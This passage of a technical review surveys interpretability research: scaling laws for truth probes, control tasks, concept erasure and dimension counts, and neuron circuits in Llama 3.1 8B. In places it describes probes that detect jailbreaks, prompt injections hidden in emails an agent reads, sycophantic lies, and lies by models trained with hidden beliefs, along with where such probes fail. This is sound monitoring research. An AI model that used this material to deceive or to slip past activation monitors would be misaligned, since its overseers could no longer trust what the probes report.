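The model sold as 7B actually has 7.62 billion parameters. Its floor is $0.15 \times 7.62^{-0.22} = 0.096$, and $D_0$ is $3{,}400 / 2.76 = 1{,}232$ labels. With 16,000 labels, the remaining fraction is $1{,}232 / 17{,}232 = 0.071$, and the predicted error is $0.096 + 0.404 \times 0.071 = 0.125$. The measured error was 0.15. The same calculation for other sizes and numbers of labels gives:

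| Model | Labels | Error from the law | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6,200 | 0.163 | 0.20 |
| 7B | 16,000 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| 14B | 3,700 | 0.163 | 0.15 |
| 14B | 17,000 | 0.104 | 0.10 |
| 72B | 790 | 0.207 | 0.15 |
| 72B | 2,900 | 0.112 | 0.10 |

The law predicts results well for the 14B model, but its predictions are too good for the 7B model and too poor for the 72B model with few labels. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the root-mean-square error is 0.030.

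All of these models were part of the fit, so the table shows only how well the formula describes them. Wu and Wei also fitted the laws to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up, for several families, both probes and all six of their tasks. At the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. They emphasize this figure, but only 47% were that close over whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million. The laws did predict better than assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last one. At the largest number of labels, 72% of the laws' predictions were within 25% of the measured error, compared with 49% under that assumption.

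### Other families and other tasks

Truth probes improve with model size in all five families, but at different rates. Doubling the size multiplies the error of CC++ by 0.76 in Qwen3.5, 0.79 in Gemma-4, 0.86 in Qwen2.5, 0.89 in OLMo-3 and 0.93 in Ministral-3. If these trends continued, the error would reach 0.01 at about 600 billion parameters in Qwen3.5 and at over 200 trillion in Qwen2.5. Both extrapolations are unreliable because the largest models used to fit the trends have 9 billion and 72 billion parameters, respectively.

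Some of the slopes are also poorly determined. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and any two points lie on a line. In Qwen2.5, the exponent is 0.22 for the whole family, but it ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 when Wu and Wei fitted the law to two neighbouring sizes at a time. It became stable only when the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest. The constant $B$ also varies, from about 400 in Qwen3.5 to 3,400 in Qwen2.5, so an 8B model needs about 140 labels to get halfway in Qwen3.5 and 1,200 in Qwen2.5.

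The five other tasks use minimal pairs too. *General harm* asks whether a request is harmful. *Jailbreak* hides the request in text meant to make a model comply, and *prompt injection* hides it in data that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *Policy violation* asks whether some content breaks a given rule. In *sycophancy*, a user makes a true or false claim and the assistant agrees with it either way. The results for CC++ on Qwen2.5 were:

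| Task | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | B | Labels for an error of 0.10 at 7B | The same at 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 112 | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 1,326 | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 0.86 | 3,427 | Not reached with a million | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 0.87 | 2,135 | Not reached with a million | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 111 | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | 2,388 | 220,000 | 88,000 |

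The power law in size fits all six tasks, though it fits policy violation less well, probably because the labels are noisier. The law for labels is less reliable. For prompt injection at 7B, it implies that about 440 labels are enough for an error of 0.10, but the measured number was 8,200. The measured error drops quickly and then flattens out much more gradually than the formula allows. Adding a constant for the steepness of the curve reduces the typical gap between the formula and the measured error on this task from 0.045 to 0.015. The last-token probe also needs that constant for truth.

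### Reading the network or learning the task

A probe trained on many labels might learn the task from them instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced control tasks with random labels to check for this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers, to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech or, for the control, its random tag. They call the gap in accuracy between the two tasks *selectivity*.

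| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorizing. This is the main argument for low-capacity probes. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer was slightly more accurate than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was 5.4 points more selective.

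The test relies on the assumption that only the probe can supply the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this because its prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. If the network's activations make it easy to tell which word is present, random tags attached to words also become easy to learn, so low selectivity can result from the network as well as the probe.

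Wu and Wei ran no control tasks, but their design partly guards against memorization, as control tasks do. Memorizing that "United States Army" goes with true statements doesn't help the probe, because the phrase also appears in false ones, and the probe is tested on relations it hasn't seen. Their results also suggest that the answer comes from the network rather than the probe. They probed saved copies of OLMo-3 7B from different stages of its training, using the same statements and the same kind of last-token probe. With a million labels, the error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the finished model. Although a probe on a larger model has more weights to fit, it needs fewer labels. With CC++ on Qwen2.5, the halfway point drops from about 8,200 labels at 0.5B to 240 at 72B.

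A good control targets the shortcut a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

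For the Wikidata statements, the obvious shortcut for a probe is to detect association instead of truth. Bruce Darnell probably appears with the United States Army more often in the training text than with the Marine Corps. Minimal pairs balance the words themselves but not how strongly they are associated. Gurnee and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their falsehood probes.

### Negation, counting and flattery

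Negated statements can show whether a probe detects truth or association. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, even though Paris and Australia aren't closely associated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on statements about cities without negation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones, as a probe for association would. Probes from the middle layers were accurate on both kinds.

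All 37 of Wu and Wei's templates are affirmative, so their truth data can't rule out this failure. It's less of a concern for the last-token probe, because its best layers come well after the ones that gave inverted answers. CC++ reads every layer, including the early ones, and could be using them.

Even a probe from a late layer may not transfer to harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. A probe trained on equations with two arithmetic operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city also made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Poulis and colleagues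 didn't check whether the model itself could answer the harder questions, so in some cases there may have been no answer to read.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, instead varied the kind of truth, using definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, they asked the model science and maths questions, repeated them with a note giving a supposed expert's answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. Wu and Wei's sycophancy task is different because they wrote the assistant's replies in advance. A probe can solve it by recognizing that the user's claim is false, without detecting whether a model has changed its answer because of flattery or pressure.

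A general truth direction can exist even when probes fail to transfer between domains. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their domains together, it did well on every one, including sycophancy. They then removed that direction from the activations and retrained, and repeating this kept producing new directions that worked across domains. The first five were perpendicular to one another and accurate in every domain, so a probe can read truth from just one direction even though the model represents it in many. After removing the shared directions, they could still find others that worked for a single domain and were close to useless elsewhere.

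Superposition, the packing of many concepts into fewer dimensions, is a more general reason why a probe can fail on new material. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out that a concept can be linearly *encoded* without being linearly *readable*, because superposition can bend a straight boundary between "present" and "absent". A linear probe may then be perfect on the combinations of concepts it was trained on and fail on new ones. For a million concepts, of which 100 are present at once, they estimate that nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions and linear ones about 20,000. A typical residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which falls in between. The small neural networks that Wu and Wei tried brought no improvement, but they weren't designed to search for a small set of concepts that together explain the activations, as these nonlinear methods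 do.

### Access and use

A probe that reads only truth shows that the information is accessible in the activations, but the model may not use it to produce its answers. In Gemma 2-2B, for example, a detector identified the invented names perfectly but gave no control over whether the model made up an answer.

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth directions affect a model's output by adding them to the activations of Llama-8B while it answered factual questions. They measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions, which favours directions found on factual data. One explanation they suggest is that the general direction is a blend of specific ones, and that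 only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would still be more useful for detecting false statements.

### Truth and belief

The labels in Wu and Wei's truth task come from Wikidata, not from the model. If Bruce Darnell never appeared in a model's training data, the model's activations don't contain the answer, and the probe's error rises. Larger models store more facts, so the law for $E(N)$ reflects changes in both how many facts models store and how easily a probe can read them.

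The sycophancy task helps to separate facts a model doesn't know from facts that are hard to read from it. The task uses only the truth pairs, about an eighth of the total, in which a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, judged both the true and the false version correctly. On these, CC++ at 7B reached an error of 0.10 with 3,000 labels, which it never did on the full set. Much of the error floor at 7B therefore probably comes from facts the model doesn't know, although the wording also differs between the tasks and some facts will have passed by luck. But ignorance can't explain all of the error, because the 0.5B base model, a close relative of the one used to select the facts, didn't reach 0.10 even with a million labels. The error also kept falling as models grew, so the same facts seem to be easier to read in larger models.

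A model can also absorb a popular misconception. A probe that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would then get that statement wrong, and training on truth labels would push the probe towards tracking something other than those beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that even if language models have beliefs, the truth probes of the time were unlikely to measure them, for conceptual reasons. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* summarizes their experiments on LLaMA 30B, in which the two methods they tested also failed to generalize in basic ways.

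A direct test needs models whose beliefs are known and differ from their statements. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) used 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, lie detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters, which resembles Wu and Wei's trend. Both probes that read activations did much worse on the models with hidden beliefs. A judge that read the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the beliefs had been confirmed from that same reasoning.

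Labels for belief could also come from behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions are good enough that Smolin considers "belief" a useful description. A probe trained on these degrees of belief would at least target the model's beliefs, but collecting them would require questioning each model separately, whereas one set of Wikidata labels served all 20.

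## Singular or plural, counted in directions

Each time Ying and colleagues removed a truth direction and trained a new probe, they found another direction that worked. Counting the rounds until no new direction works seems like a way to measure how many directions a concept takes up. Grammatical number is convenient for testing this because it has only two values, and the verb form in a language model's output shows which one the model used, as in "the kids walk" rather than "the kids walks".

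Grammatical number is also easy to read. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that, at every layer of BERT, linear probes on the vectors for nouns and verbs remove nearly all uncertainty about whether the word is singular or plural. It is much less clear how many directions carry such a concept. For two-valued concepts, one method gives dozens of directions and another always gives one.

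### Removing directions until nothing is left

*Concept erasure* means removing a concept from a network's activations while changing everything else as little as possible. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender, and they introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works like this:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the concept from the activations $x$.
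2. Remove the classifier's direction from every vector, replacing $x$ with $x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$. All the vectors now score zero on $w$.
3. Fit a new classifier to the edited vectors and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

For a two-valued concept, each round removes one direction, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. So the number of rounds seems to equal the number of directions that carry the concept.

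Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for English words. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85%, because INLP only blocks linear classifiers. They wrote that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

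In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) used almost the same procedure on models trained on video. They needed about 20 directions for whether an event is physically possible and 40 to 50 for which way an object moves, rising to 80 near the output. They took this as evidence that the models represent physics in a distributed way.

### Removing the concept in one step

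*LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can predict a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector differs between the concept's values. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's expected loss is at least as high as it would be if every example were replaced by the average of its class. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the examples identical, and the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

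For singular and plural, the two averages differ by a single vector $d$, so an edit that eliminates $d$ is enough. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that does this while changing the activations least, measured by the mean squared change. For a two-valued concept it comes down to

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot d}\, d, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1} d ,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. LEACE reads the concept along $w$, which corrects for irrelevant variation, and subtracts along $d$. INLP reads and subtracts along the same vector.

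The guarantee doesn't cover *ranking*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose singular words always give a reading of 0, while plural words give 1 two-thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a random plural word outranks a random singular one two times in three, which is an AUC of 0.67.

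To erase 18 parts of speech from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of categories. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. The choice of method also affected where the concept seemed to matter most, since BERT's predictions suffered most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

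Much of what INLP removes may have little to do with the concept. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), one projection along the difference in averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Most of INLP's other effects on the word vectors appeared after gender had become unreadable.

### What one direction holds

LEACE finds one direction for any two-valued concept, so a count of one is not specific to grammatical number. A more informative measure is how much of the model's information about grammatical number that direction holds. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured this in GPT-2 large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The study used LEACE to find a direction for verbal number in the vector from which each model predicts its next word. In GPT-2 large, reading that direction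 means taking a weighted sum of 1,280 activations.

Guerner and colleagues measured information using the model's own probabilities for singular and plural verbs, so they needed no extra classifier. Correlations complicate this measurement. For example, if a model used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal the number even after a perfect erasure. To break the correlation, they combined the number component from one text with the remainder of the vector from another. They also tested the method on grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2.

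| Share of information | Number, GPT-2 large | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the concept, missing from the rest of the vector | 78% | 76% | 57% |
| About the concept, available from the direction alone | 52% | 55% | 34% |
| About the next word otherwise, kept by the rest | 100% | 105% | 95% |

(The last row can exceed 100% because it compares an amount measured after mixing with one measured before.) Removing the direction takes away about three-quarters of the information about number and does almost no other damage, but the direction alone supplies only about half of that information. A good part of it therefore depends on the direction and the rest of the vector together.

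Half was enough to control which verb form the models favored. Guerner and colleagues replaced the number component with one from texts that called for a singular or a plural verb, then checked which form the model gave the higher probability. In both models, the form matching the replacement was the more probable one almost as often as the correct form had been originally. The replacement failed for French gender, which they attribute to the French model's smaller size and training set.

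A single axis also controls grammatical number in larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. The method finds the axis from how small changes in the activations affect the model's preference for singular or plural verbs. Reversing the sign of only the activations' component along that axis during text generation produced verbs of the wrong number. To limit side effects, the intervention acts only where the model gives enough probability to "is", "are", "was" or "were". The estimate of the axis stabilized after 64 example prompts.

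### Why the two counts disagree

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, explain how one concept can give both a low count and a high one. Let $S$ be a hidden quantity that is positive for plural and negative for singular, and let $N$ be unrelated noise. The network has two activations:

$$x = (S + aN,\; N)$$

The constant $a$ sets how much noise gets into the first activation. A single direction is enough to read the concept exactly, since the weights $(1, -a)$ give $S + aN - aN = S$. With $a = 1$, this is the earlier example in which the best probe was neuron A minus neuron B.

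INLP finds $(1, -a)$ in its first round and removes it. What remains lies along the perpendicular direction, $(a, 1)$, and the reading there is

$$a(S + aN) + N = aS + (a^2 + 1)N .$$

Unless $a$ is zero, this still contains $S$. A second classifier therefore succeeds, and the count rises to two. LEACE also reads along $(1, -a)$, but it subtracts along $(1, 0)$, because the averages for singular and plural differ only in the first activation. That leaves $(aN, N)$, which is pure noise. With $a = 1$ and the same noise in two texts, the numbers are:

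| | Plural text | Singular text |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ and $N$ | 1 and 2 | −1 and 2 |
| Activations | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| After one round of INLP | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| After LEACE | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

How much survives the first round depends on the noise. If $S$ and $N$ follow the same normal distribution, $S$ and the leftover $S + 2N$ have the same sign 65% of the time. If the noise is a tenth as strong, the figure rises to 94%, so a second classifier would look nearly as good as the first.

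Jin and colleagues prove that the count is one when $a = 0$ and two for every other value. Changing $a$ doesn't change how much information the activations hold, because subtracting $a$ times the second activation from the first undoes the mixing. The count can be higher with more activations. Jin and colleagues also mixed a concept made of two numbers into eight activations and removed one direction at a time. The count was two when the mixing was a pure rotation. It was eight, the whole space, in all 50 mixings that stretched some directions three times as much as others, and in every mixing that stretched them more unevenly.

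The procedure can even count more directions than the space has dimensions. Jin and colleagues used the video study's training settings and stopping rule on an artificial angle stored in four activations. Without mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With $a = 1$, it ran for 5.75 rounds on average, with a cap of eight. Each round removes two directions, so simple counting would give more than 11 directions in a four-dimensional space. This happens because later probes can point partly back into directions already removed.

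Jin and colleagues accept that a real network has one particular set of activations, and that a count in those activations is a fact about that network, as long as researchers say that they are measuring the network's geometry in those coordinates. But they also cite a proof by Roeder and colleagues that, for a broad family of models, training determines the representation only up to this kind of mixing. Two equally good networks could therefore give different counts while representing the same things. The same caution applies to the successive truth directions that Ying and colleagues found, which show that truth remains readable after each removal but not that the model stores it several times over.

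### Five quantities called "dimension"

Jin and colleagues distinguish five quantities that people might mean by the number of dimensions of a concept:

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Generating dimension | Number of hidden variables that determine the label | 1 |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Fewest directions whose readings hold everything the activations reveal about the concept | 1 |
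| Cross-covariance rank | Number of independent directions in which the activations vary together with the label | 1 |
| Linear guarding rank | Fewest dimensions a linear edit must remove to make a chosen class of readers fail | 1 |
| Erasure count | Rounds of removal before a new classifier fails | 1 if $a = 0$, otherwise 2 |

Of these counts, the sufficient linear dimension measures how much of a network must be read. The guarding rank measures how much must be removed to hide a concept, and the erasure count depends on the removal procedure as well as the network. The cross-covariance rank can't exceed one for a two-valued concept, whatever the network. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) makes a similar distinction between INLP, which removes every subspace that predicts the labels, and its own search for the smallest subspace in which a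 probe can learn them.

By this standard, it is unclear whether number in GPT-2 large is one-dimensional, because the direction that Guerner and colleagues tested supplied only half the information. But their framework may understate what one direction can do. It splits each vector into a concept direction and everything perpendicular to it, so the same vector must be used for both reading and removal. In the example with $S$ and $N$, no single vector works perfectly for both unless $a$ is zero. Reading along $(1, 0)$ picks up noise, and removing $(1, -a)$ leaves some of $S$ behind.

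### A stress test on a video model

To see whether the problem arises outside artificial data, Jin and colleagues used V-JEPA 2, one of the video models Joseph and colleagues studied. The concept was whether a hand is touching an object. They took 1,024 activations per image and mixed them in ways that stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others. After removing ten directions, they undid the mixing and trained a new classifier on separate images.

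Before any removal, the AUC was 0.822 with and without mixing. After ten removals, it was 0.665 for the original activations and 0.776 on average for the mixed ones. The mixed version scored higher in all 25 comparisons. The images, labels and initial information were identical, so the gap came from the geometry in which the directions were removed. In a related test, pure rotations made no difference, and neither did stretching when Jin and colleagues defined "perpendicular" using the covariance of the activations, which adjusts to the stretching. They claim only that covariance gives consistent answers, not that it is the correct geometry for meaning.

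The test doesn't show how many directions contact takes up. It used five mixings chosen in advance, which may not be typical, and Jin and colleagues call the work exploratory. The labels are also imperfect, since the presence of a marked object is almost enough to predict them. Jin and colleagues didn't repeat the video study, whose other evidence doesn't rely on the count. By adjusting all the probe directions at one layer, Joseph and colleagues could bring the direction of motion that a probe decoded afterwards to within 0.5° of a target. Adjusting a single probe direction left an error of more than 80°. These results show control over the probe's reading, but they don't establish control over the model's behaviour.

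### Five ways to find the subspace

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compared five methods for finding a concept's subspace. They didn't test grammatical number. The closest concept they tested was the gender of people described in short biographies, which also has two values in their labels. They found each subspace using one set of BERT vectors, trained classifiers on a second and tested them on a third.

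| Method | Accuracy inside the subspace | Accuracy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Principal components of the class averages | 99.2% | 58.2% |
| Covariance with the label | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Random direction | 60.3% | 99.1% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. All five methods find a subspace from which gender can be read almost perfectly, but removing the subspaces found by the first two barely reduces how well gender can be read from the rest of the vector. The first row is in effect one round of INLP, and it shows why INLP needs so many rounds.

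Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept's subspace may not be unique and that the network stores gender redundantly. The direction given by covariance with the label supports these conclusions, because it differs from the classifier's direction and predicts gender almost as well. High accuracy outside a classifier's direction is weaker evidence, because a single hidden quantity produces the same pattern in the example with $S$ and weak noise. To say that a subspace contains a concept, one has to check both columns.

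LEACE's 58.6% is also above the 53.5% for guessing, although the theorem guarantees no leakage. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute the averages, and the averages of new data differ slightly. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the figure rose to 68.5%. Jin and colleagues measured the same effect with an artificial concept that occupied exactly one of 1,024 dimensions. After a one-step erasure based on 100 examples, a new classifier had an AUC of 0.881. With 8,000 examples the AUC was still 0.572, while removing the true direction lowered it to 0.499. Some of the extra rounds in an erasure count may therefore result from too few examples.

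The choice of examples matters, as well as how many there are. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* found signs that BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs. A direction fitted to verbs may therefore predict poorly whether a noun is plural, even if one direction is enough for each.

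## Singular or plural, counted in neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looks for the individual neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B continue with "is" or "are". Reading grammatical number along a direction doesn't reveal which parts of the model computed it. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. The aim is to find a *circuit*, a small set of units that together account for the model's behaviour on one task. The test is whether the circuit controls the verb form. It should produce the right form with the other neurons disabled, and the model should fail without it.

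### Keeping a few neurons and averaging the rest

The sentences come from a benchmark with four templates. The simplest gives the model "The parents", which needs a plural verb such as "are". In another, a second noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence has a partner in which the subject switches between singular and plural ("The secretary near the cars"). For each template, the team used 300 pairs to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

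The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let $m$ be the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a set of neurons $C$, the team left the activations in $C$ alone and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, which removes any information about the particular sentence. The attention parts kept running, so the circuit didn't have to move information between words by itself. Two ratios summarize the result:

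$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the average for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the average with every neuron replaced, $m(C)$ the average with only the circuit intact, and $m(\overline{C})$ the average with everything except the circuit intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

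Suppose the intact model prefers the right verb form by 5 and the fully averaged model prefers it by 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If averaging only the circuit lowers the preference to 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. Completeness matters because a model may have backups. If two separate groups of neurons could each choose the verb, a circuit with just one of them might have a faithfulness of 0.9, but its completeness would also be close to 0.9, because the other group would take over when the first was averaged.

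### Scoring every neuron at once

Trying out each neuron separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs per sentence. *Attribution* estimates all the effects together. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is

$$a = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v} ,$$

where $x$ is the sentence, $x'$ is its partner, and the derivative is the change in $m$ per unit of activation. If a neuron's activation is 2 for the plural subject and 0.5 for the singular one, and each unit adds 0.3 to $m$, the score is 0.45. A single backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the derivatives for all neurons. The team averaged the scores over the training pairs and took the $k$ highest as the circuit.

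A derivative is accurate only for small changes because networks are nonlinear. *Integrated gradients* addresses this by averaging the derivative over several points between the two activations. Here it uses ten points, which takes ten backward passes, and the result is still noisy in deep models.

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, needs one pass. It treats nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention pattern, as constants with the values they take on the given sentence. This leaves one product, because each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. If the sums are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each sum by the product's derivative with respect to it and adding the results gives 24. RelP therefore halves the gradient at that point, which keeps the scores from doubling at each layer. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, since the team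 measured faithfulness and completeness on the original model.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, averaged over the four templates. The team also built circuits from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than latent circuits when the team selected units with integrated gradients, but RelP removed this difference.

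The choice of basis made a much bigger difference. Circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neuron activations, even though a layer computes its output from those same activations with a fixed matrix, which adds no information. The gap arises because each neuron contributes to the output along its own direction, which usually involves most of the output's 4,096 coordinates. If one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, a circuit built from activations can keep just that neuron, while a circuit built from outputs would need thousands of coordinates to preserve the neuron's contribution.

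The team argues that neurons are special axes because they have their own nonlinearities, while output coordinates are not. The distribution of scores fits this. Neurons had more extreme scores, so a few of them added up to a large effect. They were also spread across the model's layers, whereas the top output coordinates clustered in the last two. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the outputs, which made neurons look far worse than they are. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models.

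Two hundred out of 458,752 neurons is 0.04%, or one in 2,300. However, the count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units. In the "secretaries" template, a neuron in layer 19 that responds to plural subjects is among the top scorers at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. If the 200 include such repeats, they cover fewer than 200 different neurons. The pool of candidates is also larger, because the template sentence has six tokens, including a start marker, and so about 2.75 million neuron activations. Two hundred is 0.007% of those.

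The circuit also covers more than one concept. The top neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in the middle layers and encode the number of the noun, while those at the last word before the verb are mostly in the final layers and encode the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, so its activation alone might be enough to tell whether the subject is plural, although the team didn't test it as a detector.

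A circuit with few neurons can still be hard to understand. When the team also pruned the connections between the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. The team acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution can also find a concept that the text never mentions. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to find this intermediate step in another model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later repeated the case with neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

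For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed a threshold of 0.5% of the total score. The team picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written earlier, and sorted them into six groups. Two neurons stood for Texas, two for Dallas, six for capitals, six for states, four for saying a capital and three for saying "Austin".

The team then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. Rescaling any group except "state" could change the top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, rescaling just one of the neurons for saying a capital changed the answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas").

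This is good evidence that a few neurons influence the intermediate step. It is weaker evidence that only two neurons represent "Texas", because the team chose the 23 neurons by hand, selected a multiplier for each group, and left more than 200 high-scoring neurons unexplained.

### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers had given up on neurons as a unit of analysis because so many neurons are polysemantic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, provided some of the best-known evidence for using learned features instead. They trained an SAE with about a million latents on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In a random sample of latents, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers. The researchers also saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the latents and their best-matching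 neurons.

They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use those explanations to predict activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the latents.

The correlations rule out a one-to-one match for most latents, but not a match with a small group of neurons. If a latent were the sum of $n$ independent, equally variable neurons, its correlation with each would be $1/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below 0.3 at $n = 12$. A concept that could be read from a dozen neurons would therefore look unrelated to each of them. Random neurons may also be unrepresentative of the few hundred that attribution selects for a task.

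*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studies *transcoders*, which learn to imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output, using a wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Transcoders are popular for tracing circuits because they replace a step of computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations at one place.

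Each transcoder feature has a direction it responds to and a direction it writes. A neuron does too, if its positive and negative activations are counted as separate units. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if both of its directions match those of the same neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 (1 means identical directions). They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

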